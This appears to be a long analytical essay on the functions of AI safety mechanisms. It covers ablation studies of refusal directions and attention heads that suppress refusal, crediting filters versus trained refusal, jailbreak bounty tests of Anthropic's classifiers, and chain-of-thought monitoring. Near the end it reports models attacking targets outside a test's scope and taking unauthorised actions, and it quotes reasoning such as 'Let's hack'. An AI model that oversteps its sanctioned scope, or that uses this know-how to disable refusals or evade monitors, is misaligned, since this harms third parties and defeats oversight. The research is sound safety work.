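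Training may also continue after a mechanism has acquired its function. Suppose a company finishes safety training and then spends a month training the model on programming problems, with no dangerous questions in the data. During that month, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model would refuse. On a strict version of Godfrey-Smith's view, which ties function to recent selection, the refusal mechanism would start to lose its function. Peter Schwartz has proposed adding that a trait keeps its function through periods when selection has no variation to work on, as long as the trait is still useful. This gives the more sensible answer for the refusal mechanism. But if the month of programming weakens the mechanism, the loss won't go up, so training won't restore it.

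## What do experiments inside a model show about a refusal mechanism's function?

To learn how a refusal mechanism works, researchers change something inside a trained model and measure the effect on the model's refusals. The mechanism's history doesn't provide this information. The experiments bear directly on causal-role functions, because Cummins's definition requires that a part can actually do, within the system, what the analyst says it does.

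### What an ablation measures

A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and its parts compute activations for each one. In an ablation, a researcher replaces one part's activations with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over unrelated texts, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Let *c* be the part, *a* the replacement, and *S*(*x*) a score for the model's behavior on a request *x*, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The ablation effect is the expected change in the score:

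effect of *c* = E[*S*(*x*) with *c* set to *a*] − E[*S*(*x*)]

Here E is the average over the requests in the test. If a model normally refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests but refuses 15 after the ablation, the effect is 0.15 − 0.95 = −0.80.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend on which requests are tested, what replaces the ablated component, and how refusal is scored. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of measurement as part of the evidence. For example, if the score counts phrases such as "I cannot", a model that produces gibberish after an ablation will seem to have stopped refusing.

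If a model stops refusing when a part is removed, that part is necessary for refusals, at least under the conditions of the test. The part is sufficient if strengthening it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, though the rest of the model still has to turn the activations into words. A part can be both necessary and sufficient without being specific to refusals, because it may also affect other behaviors. To test for specificity, researchers must measure behaviors they expect to stay the same, such as answers to maths questions.

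Neuropsychologists have long looked for specificity in patients with brain damage. *Methods matter*, a guide to techniques for interfering with animals' brains, describes the classic pattern, a double dissociation. Damage to one area impairs one ability but not another, while damage to a second area does the reverse. But according to *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, Young and colleagues questioned whether single and double dissociations are a reliable basis for inferring function.

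### The same effect from different operations

Suppose that ablating one part of a model stops refusals and strengthening it causes them. The part might detect that a request is dangerous, carry a decision to refuse from one place in the model to another, or just make an apology the most likely opening, so that the rest of the refusal follows. Any of these would explain both results.

Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation shows that the part matters to a capacity, but to assign the part a causal-role function, we must also say what it does. They advise researchers to state the operation they think the part performs and then derive predictions that would fail if it did something else. For example, researchers might predict which later activations should change and which should stay the same.

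The rest of the model also reacts to an ablation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Later parts of the model often changed their behavior and made up for some of the loss. This self-repair varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected.

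Suppose an attention head normally adds 2 points to a refusal score. If researchers ablate the head and later parts of the model add 1.5 points more than usual, the score falls by only 0.5, and the head looks much less important than it was. If the later parts add 2.5 points more, the score rises by 0.5, and a head that promoted refusals looks like one that suppressed them.

An ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small region in the brains of zebra finches. They temporarily silenced it with a drug in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and sounded like those of young birds just starting to learn. This would normally suggest that Nif helps to produce the song. But when the researchers permanently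 destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with nearly normal songs.

Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. Suddenly losing these signals disrupted HVC, but it recovered within days without the birds needing to practise. HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, though not immediately after the loss.

A language model can't recover in this way because its weights stay fixed during the experiment, so in that respect every ablation is more like the drug than the permanent damage. Refusals may stop because the ablated part produced them, or because later parts were never trained to work without its signal. Researchers could train the model further after the ablation to see whether refusals return, but if the new training data contained refusals, they couldn't tell recovery from new learning.

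### One direction, then many

For each token, the activations at one point in a mid-sized model form a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across this list that researchers can strengthen or weaken. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one such direction mediated refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Weakening it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, so the paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

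This suggested a very simple causal-role description, in which everything that leads to a refusal passes through one narrow channel. The description didn't explain why the channel was there, and some models had it before safety training. It also left open whether the direction represents danger, carries the decision to refuse or produces an apology.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, each able to mediate refusal. If many directions can do this, finding one that works doesn't show that it is *the* refusal mechanism.

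### Recognising harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether the refusal direction registers harm. They used three open chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, each with seven or eight billion weights. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last of the fixed markers that the chat software adds after it.

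The models' mistakes, in which they accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones, were the most informative cases. At the end of the instruction, the activations in these cases still mostly grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. After the markers, they grouped by whether the model refused. The models seem to detect harm slightly before they settle on a refusal.

Hu and colleagues point out that researchers can often read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use for the behavior being studied. Zhao and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations. They extracted a "harmfulness direction" from the first place and a refusal direction from the second, and added each to the activations for harmless instructions. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these instructions with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. In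 Llama 2 and Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, so the evidence that refusals depend on the harmfulness direction is strongest for Llama 3.

The two directions were also quite different. In Llama 2 their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For comparison, the average similarity between the refusal direction and the activations for new instructions was 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted.

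Both directions can cause refusals, so their low similarity doesn't show what either one does. To separate their roles, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also the answer closest to a refusal. A direction that represents harm should change this answer to "Certainly", while a direction that only makes the model refuse should leave it at "No".

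Adding the harmfulness direction changed answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, weakening the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but weakening the refusal direction didn't. This is the kind of experiment Hu and colleagues recommend, because the two accounts of the refusal direction predict different answers. It supports a two-stage causal-role description, in which one part of the model detects harm and a later part makes the model decline. Because the answers were only one word long, the experiment is weaker evidence about how the refusal direction shapes a full reply.

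This description helps researchers locate some errors more precisely. When Llama 2 refused harmless instructions, its harmfulness scores were usually low, so the mistake seems to arise outside the stage that detects harm. Zhao and colleagues think superficial features of the wording may trigger such refusals, which fits the suggestion that a refusal mechanism may react to alarming words.

The experiment shows what the finished model responds to, but the mechanism's selected-effect function depends on what it responded to during training, so the experiment doesn't settle whether these refusals are malfunctions.

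Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness representation to build a safeguard called Latent Guard, which labels an instruction harmful or harmless according to which group the activations it produces resemble. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter trained for this task, on instructions that the models had handled wrongly. On harmless instructions that the models had refused, Latent Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 for Llama 2 (100% against 84.4%), Llama 3 (78.5% against 50%) and Qwen 2 (91.6% against 50%). It also did better on harmful instructions that the two Llama models had accepted, but slightly worse on those that Qwen 2 had accepted (54.6% against 59.4%).

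On the ICE theory, this gives the representation a new function, because engineers now have a plan for using it to detect harmful requests, and they have evidence that the plan works.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline for reasons that have little to do with harm, for example when a user leaves out necessary information, asks a text model to draw a picture, or asks it about its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless questions, in two chat models, Gemma 2 (nine billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). They found a direction for each category by comparing at least 32 prompts that called for a refusal with the same number of harmless prompts.

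Some of the directions were nearly the same, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes, which had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Others were almost unrelated, such as those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals, which had a similarity of −0.06.

Joad and colleagues then tested the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that each model would normally refuse half of each kind. When they added any one of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations at high strength, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts, but also at least 88% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One produced refusals that emphasized that Gemma wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

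These directions can make a model refuse nearly any request, harmful or not, so they can't be how it distinguishes a question about nerve agents from chemistry homework. Like Zhao and colleagues' results, this suggests that the model makes that distinction elsewhere and that the refusal directions act more like a switch for refusing.

Removing a general safety direction reduced Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to 11%, but Llama's only to 38%. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant paths to refusal. They cite work by Lee and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. If Llama has such backups, a part could contribute to most of its refusals without being necessary for them. But the direction may just capture Llama's refusal mechanism less well than Gemma's.

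The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what the eleven directions had in common. These are additional networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. In one layer of Gemma, about 1,400 of the 16,384 features appeared on at least one list, and 591 appeared on all eleven. The researchers suggest that refusals share a core of features, and that other features add a particular style or subject.

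If the same core helps a model decline both to explain a nerve agent and to draw a picture, it is less clear that the core is *for* safety. It still counts as a safety component in the broad sense, because it helps reduce harm. But training may have strengthened it because it helped with many kinds of refusals, most of which didn't protect anyone. Some of the shared features also seemed to detect harmful content when researchers examined them with one dataset, and requests beyond the model's abilities when they used another. A researcher who used only one dataset would probably give such a feature too narrow a name.

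### Parts that suppress refusals

Some parts of a model make refusals less likely. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for such parts in ten reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models included several versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning. The researchers trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. The probe was right on over 95% of held-out examples.

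They then applied the probe to every token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, which gave fewer harmful answers, had little or no cliff.

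To find the cause, the researchers fed the output of each attention head separately to the probe. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in the later layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. When they ablated about 3% of the heads, the rate of harmful answers in the poorly aligned models fell below 10%. Without ablation, the rates in two DeepSeek models were about 32% for plain harmful requests, and 19% and 38% for requests disguised to get past safeguards. The paper isn't consistent about whether the 3% refers to all heads or only to those that lower the score.

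Yin and colleagues take the high score during the reasoning to mean that the model intends to refuse. This is uncertain because the probe was trained on refusals from a collection of harmful requests and other examples from ordinary conversations. A probe that only recognised harmful subjects could have been just as accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the high score may show that the model registers harm rather than that it is about to refuse.

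The ablation result depends less on the probe, because it is based on the model's answers. But a model whose text had partly broken down would also give fewer harmful answers. The researchers adjusted the size of the activations to prevent this. They also ablated at most 3% of the heads when generating text, because ablating many more could make the text collapse. They warn that ablation may harm the model's performance in other areas and that self-repair limits the effect of ablation.

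If the result holds, these heads have a causal-role function that presumably nobody designed. They hinder the model's capacity to refuse and contribute to its capacity to comply with harmful requests. An analysis of the refusal mechanism that included only the parts that promote refusal would predict too many refusals.

It is less clear whether suppressing refusals is also the heads' selected-effect function. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to, for example, maths problems. This training could strengthen heads that help the model move from its reasoning to an answer, whatever the question. Suppressing refusals would then be a side effect, like the heart's throbbing. Alternatively, if the training data contained many harmful questions with full answers, suppressing refusals may have lowered the loss directly. Researchers could look for evidence of the first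 explanation by checking whether the same heads help with harmless maths problems.

The developers can use the finding without settling this question. Yin and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, with the largest drop in refusal score. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31.2% to 3% in the other. Training on the full set reduced the rates to 2.5% and 1% but needed more than fifty times as many examples.

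### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody has a blueprint of a refusal mechanism to check these descriptions against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502 chip. This 1970s chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

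"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

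Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and games differ in which circuits they need to start. The chip's designers can't have intended any transistor for *Donkey Kong*, because the game came out in 1981, several years after the chip.

The conclusion is also wrong as a claim about causal-role functions. The transistor contributes to the chip's capacity to run *Donkey Kong* by helping to add numbers or perform some similar step. Its function is that contribution, whereas running the game is the capacity we want to explain. Calling a component a "refusal head" because refusals stop without it could be the same mistake.

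Some of the transistors whose removal made no difference may still be essential for other programs, or for a later part of the same game. Similarly, a part of a model that seems irrelevant to refusals on a test of 100 harmful English requests might matter for refusing harmful requests in Welsh.

The comparison is not a reason to dismiss the refusal experiments, which did more than remove parts. Zhao and colleagues compared two directions in a task where the two should have opposite effects, and Joad and colleagues checked that random sets of features had much weaker effects than the sets they had selected. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. A one-word question about harm similarly isolates one step of a model's behavior, though less completely.

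### Does a network have purposes of its own?

The chip's designers could have explained what each circuit was for, but a language model's developers can't do the same for its attention heads. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), nevertheless argues that neural networks have purposes. He is replying to philosophers who doubt that a network is a real mechanism, since it is a mathematical description that leaves out most physical details.

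One of Rabiza's replies is that networks are "teleofunctional mechanisms", meaning we can define them by their purposes. Engineers design computing systems to change some values into others according to rules. A network does this with lists of numbers, following rules it learned in training, and its parts contribute by working together. Rabiza concludes that to judge whether a network fulfils its purpose, we have to take it apart and find out what the parts contribute.

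This is a reasonable description of a whole network, but the purpose is too general to help with refusals. A model that writes a recipe for a nerve agent follows its learned rules just as exactly as one that declines, and the heads that suppress refusals do too. By this standard, a model would fail only if something like a hardware fault made it depart from those rules. To count the recipe as a failure, we need a more specific purpose, such as the developers' aim of withholding help with weapons.

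Rabiza also writes that parts of a network develop specialised roles that are "frequently unanticipated by designers". If so, the designers' purpose for the whole network doesn't automatically give each part a purpose. A car is for transport, but a loose panel that rattles in it isn't for anything. Garson could say that the history of training supplies the missing purposes, but he would need to show that training involves selection, which is difficult to argue for gradient descent. Without some such addition, Rabiza's argument gives more support to investigating what parts contribute than to saying what they are for.

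In one of his examples, researchers went further than ablation to identify what a component contributes. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the parts of an image-recognition network that detect curves. They worked out how the network combines simple lines into curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same. The hand-built detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This similarity is stronger evidence than an ablation effect, because a network built from a wrong account of the detectors would probably have behaved differently.

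For refusals, the equivalent would be a hand-built mechanism that declines the same requests as the trained one and makes the same mistakes. If the trained model refused requests from network defenders, a faithful copy would too, and the developers would still have to say whether they wanted those refusals.

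## How much of a system's safety should be credited to one filter?

We can know what a filter contributes to a system without knowing how much it contributes. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot with two safeguards, a filter that checks each request and a model trained to refuse harmful ones. With both off, the chatbot answers all 1,000. The filter alone stops 900, and refusal alone stops 850. With both on, they stop 960.

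The filter alone would stop 900 requests, and the model alone would decline 850. These add up to 1,750, more than the 960 the two stop together, because the 790 requests that either would stop (900 + 850 − 960) are counted twice. The filter stops another 110 that the model would have answered, and the model declines another 60 that the filter lets through.

The filter contributes 900 stops if we compare the filter alone with no protection, but 960 − 850 = 110 if we compare the complete system with the same system minus the filter. Both figures are correct. Cummins's definition doesn't involve amounts, so we can't use it to choose between them.

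### Splitting the credit

Neither way of counting gives figures that add up to the system's 960 stops. If we count each safeguard alone, the total is 1,750. If we count only what each adds to the other, the total is 110 + 60 = 170, which leaves 790 stops credited to neither.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does add up. We imagine building the system one part at a time, note how much each part raises the result when it arrives, and average over every possible order. If *v* is the number of requests that a set of parts stops, the filter's share is:

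½ × [*v*(filter) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ × [*v*(filter and refusal) − *v*(refusal)] = ½ × 900 + ½ × 110 = 505

Refusal's share is ½ × 850 + ½ × 60 = 455, and the two shares add up to 960. This gives each safeguard full credit for the requests that only it stops and half the credit for the 790 that either would stop.

Crediting the filter with the average, 505 requests, seems fair, but no change the company could make would have that effect. If the company switches the filter off, 110 more requests get through. If another developer puts the filter in front of a model with no safety training, the filter stops 900. The average is mainly useful for dividing something up, such as next year's budget between the team that builds the filter and the team that trains the model.

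Even then, the filter team could increase its share without making anyone safer. Suppose it installs a second copy of the filter, which stops the same 900 requests. The system still stops 960. With three parts, there are now six possible orders, and the averages are about 318 for each copy and 323 for refusal. The filter team's credit rises from 505 to 637, and the training team's falls by the same amount.

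### What the logs record

Companies often have logs rather than experimental results. The filter acts first in this system, so the logs show 900 blocks by the filter and 60 refusals by the model, and the filter seems to provide about 94% of the protection. If engineers ran the filter only on requests that the model had agreed to answer, the logs would show 850 refusals and 110 blocks, though the same 960 requests would fail. Evaluators also can't use the logs to count the requests that both the filter and the model would stop, because the model never receives the requests that the filter blocks. They have to send those requests to the model with the filter off.

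A vendor who advertises that this filter stops 96% of harmful requests is crediting one part with the result of the whole system. A manager may make the opposite mistake and call the filter nearly useless because it adds only 110 stops. If a bad update disables the model's refusals, the filter will still stop 900 requests, including 790 that the model used to refuse. Removing a part may have little effect because something else takes over, as in self-repair inside a model.

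### When both safeguards miss the same requests

A backup is less useful if it fails on the same requests as the safeguard it backs up. In the example, the filter misses 10% of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the model fails to decline 15%. If these failures were independent, 10% × 15% = 1.5% of the requests, or 15, would get through. Instead, 40 get through, because the model declines 85% of all the harmful requests but only 60 of the 100 that the filter misses.

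Engineers call this correlated failure. An unusual wording might hide the danger from both safeguards, or the developers might have trained both on similar examples. An evaluator who tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the miss rates would underestimate the number of dangerous answers the system gives by more than half.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much some real classifiers agree in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic trains filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two of the classifiers were language models of different sizes that read the text of an exchange, and another was a probe on the protected model's activations.

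The probe's scores agreed less with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers don't.

Less correlated scores are probably not the whole explanation, because the probe also outperformed the smaller text classifier when each worked alone. An evaluator needs a count of shared misses to know how good the backup is, and a correlation between scores doesn't provide that count.

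### The same filter with a new model

Suppose the developer updates the chatbot's model to make it more helpful. Refusal alone now stops only 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and 70 requests pass both safeguards. The filter is unchanged and still stops 900 by itself.

| Of 1,000 harmful requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard would stop | 790 | 470 |
| Only the filter stops | 110 | 430 |
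| Only the model declines | 60 | 30 |
| Get through | 40 | 70 |

The filter now adds 430 to the model, up from 110, and its Shapley value has risen from 505 to 665. A manager who rewarded the filter team for these increases would be rewarding a decline elsewhere in the system. The filter has the same design function and performs it exactly as well as before.

The figure of 110 therefore describes the filter together with the old model and these particular requests, and it is a mistake to apply it to another system. Doing so can also overstate the filter's benefit. If a vendor measured 430 with a permissive model, a customer whose own model already refuses most of the same requests will get less benefit than that figure suggests.

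The system now stops 930 of the 1,000 requests, down from 960, but this small drop doesn't reflect how much backup it has lost. If the filter fails, 500 requests will get through, compared with 150 before the update.

### Harmless requests

The filter also blocks some harmless requests by mistake. Suppose the evaluator sends 10,000 harmless requests to the chatbot with its old model. The filter alone blocks 100 and the model alone declines 200. They have 50 of these refusals in common, so together they refuse 250 requests. Adding the filter to the model therefore stops another 110 of the 1,000 harmful requests and another 50 of the 10,000 harmless ones.

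Only ten of the school service's 100,000 chemistry questions that week came from people who wanted a weapon. Adding the filter there would stop about one more dangerous request and 500 more harmless ones. With the new model, the company would stop about four more dangerous requests and the same 500 harmless ones, if the wrong refusals stayed the same. Whether either result is worthwhile depends on what one person could do with a dangerous answer, which these counts don't measure.

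### Adding the parts one at a time

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. This version combines an input classifier with an output classifier that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. A language model writes training examples for the classifiers from a constitution, which is a set of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

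The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for nearly all the questions in a subject. They then replayed a random tenth of the attackers' requests against systems with progressively more safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half as much harmful detail as an unprotected model would normally give. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model without safety training. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

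The improvements of 2 percentage points for safety training, 12 for the input classifier and 1.5 for the output classifier come from adding the safeguards in a single order, so they may not reflect how much credit each one deserves. The comparison covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three safeguards. If the researchers had added the output classifier before the input classifier, the output classifier might have received most of the credit. In another of their tests, on attacks unlike those in the training data, output classifiers did better than input classifiers.

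The comparison also shows that counting blocked attacks overstates how much harm a filter prevents. About 84% of the attacks failed even against the model with no safeguards, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers no longer gave them what they originally wanted. At that rate, a filter that blocked 100 of these attacks would have prevented about 16 harmful answers.

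In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 attacks and removed any that didn't work on an unprotected model, so the baseline was like the one in the invented example. A model with only safety training blocked 14% of these attacks, while the system with improved classifiers blocked more than 95%.

Safety training had similar results in both tests if we count only attacks that would have succeeded without any safeguards. It stopped about two of every 16 such attacks in the replay, or one in eight, and 14% in this test. The overall figures differ much more, with 86% of attacks getting past safety training in this test and 14% in the replay, mostly because the replay figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The models and attacks differed, so the similarity may be partly luck.

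In one apparent universal jailbreak, the output classifier correctly flagged the harmful content, but a bug in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug, as Leveson's account of system accidents would lead us to expect.

### What the classifiers cost

The prototype had strong results, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

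Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for filtering in stages. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Next, they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier. In the final system, a probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

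These systems were compared on how much computing they required, how often they refused requests in real traffic, and how many serious weaknesses testers found. A weakness counted as serious if one method of attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
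| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the evidence for greater safety is weaker because it depends on very few events. If the final system were no safer than the oldest one, we would expect about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but would still see one or none about 12% of the time. The result also depends on who tests the system. Experts outside the main testing program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

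The improvement in refusals depends on which system the final one is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems just before it.

The four systems also protected different models. The first design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues say the change of model between the first two designs probably matters little, because the earlier study found that a system's resistance to attack depends mostly on its classifiers.

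This assumption is reasonable if safety training stops only about one in eight of the attacks, because the model and the classifiers then can't both stop many of the same attacks. It would be a poor assumption for a model that refuses most attacks by itself, like the old model in the invented example.

### What a developer has to show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards by their purpose, as technical measures that developers use to prevent people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. But a developer who follows AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) has to show more than that a safeguard has this purpose.

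The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and, ideally, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. This determines which capacity of the system the parts are supposed to explain, a choice that Cummins's account leaves to the analyst. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular retests, and judges whether all of this shows that the system meets the requirements. The evidence can come from testing safeguards individually or all together, and AISI recommends that outsiders gather or check it.

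*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this process for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to argue that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't create more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. The safety case considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

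In the main evaluation, hired attackers test the refusal training and the input and output classifiers together. The developer records how many harmful requests each attacker gets the system to fulfil and how long this takes, which doesn't require dividing the credit between refusals and filters.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the attackers' work. When the system would have banned an attacker, it tells them so and adds time to their score. A different team finds out how long a person would need to get around a ban. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains more generally that testing every safeguard at once is often difficult in practice.

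The filter can also contribute by helping to get attackers banned. In the example, the classifiers log each harmful request they block, and users who keep making suspicious requests lose their accounts. When the filter blocks a request that the model would have declined anyway, it doesn't prevent an additional harmful answer, but the log entry may help to get the attacker banned. An evaluator who counted only the requests that got through would miss this contribution.

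The developer then has to turn the attackers' results into an estimate of harm. Suppose an unprotected assistant would save a novice 80 hours on a dangerous project, but getting past the safeguards takes 90 hours. The novice would do better without the assistant, even though they could eventually get the answers from it. Clymer and colleagues' calculation also includes estimates of how long different people would keep trying.

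The number of requests a filter blocks can be a very misleading measure of how much it contributes to a system's safety. Someone who is blocked 20 times and succeeds on the next attempt adds 20 blocks to the logs but still gets the answer.

The estimate of harm is only as reliable as the experts' judgements about what novices would do, which are hard to check. But Clymer and colleagues make the developer defend an assumption that evaluators often leave unstated, that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product.

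### A test with the classifiers off

Evaluators sometimes leave out a safeguard on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when asked to complete a cybersecurity test, would also attack targets outside the test. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment, so the attacks couldn't harm anyone. It also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block such activity, to find out what the model would attempt without them.

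GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The 29.2% figure applies to Astra without its classifiers, in this simulation and with these instructions. We can't infer from it how often the public version would complete such an attack. AISI removed only the classifiers, so the tested model still had OpenAI's other safeguards, which include trained refusals and after-the-fact detection.

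We also can't infer from the figure how much the classifiers contribute. To learn that, an evaluator would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on and compare the two rates. The reduction could be anywhere from zero, if the classifiers stopped no attacks, to 29.2 percentage points, if they stopped all of them. Any result in that range is compatible with OpenAI's intention that the classifiers block such attacks.

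The instructions and the simulation matter too. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior.

Turning off a safeguard can be risky outside a simulation. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access and no cyber classifiers in an earlier AISI test, and took two actions that AISI hadn't authorised. We don't know whether the classifiers would have stopped them.

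AISI also disabled the models' safeguards in the test that Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed. Nobody was watching the network for intruders or responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off a set of Windows defences that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI would have to run the attack again with those defences on to find out how much they would have contributed.

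## Does a readable chain of thought have the function of making a model monitorable?

A company can build a monitor purely for oversight, but if the monitor reads a model's reasoning, it depends on text that the company trained the model to write for another purpose.

Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input to the next step. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two.

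The chain of thought sometimes reveals misbehavior too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". About forty researchers signed this position paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. They recommend monitoring the chain of thought as one safeguard among several and warn that it may not stay readable.

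### What training rewards

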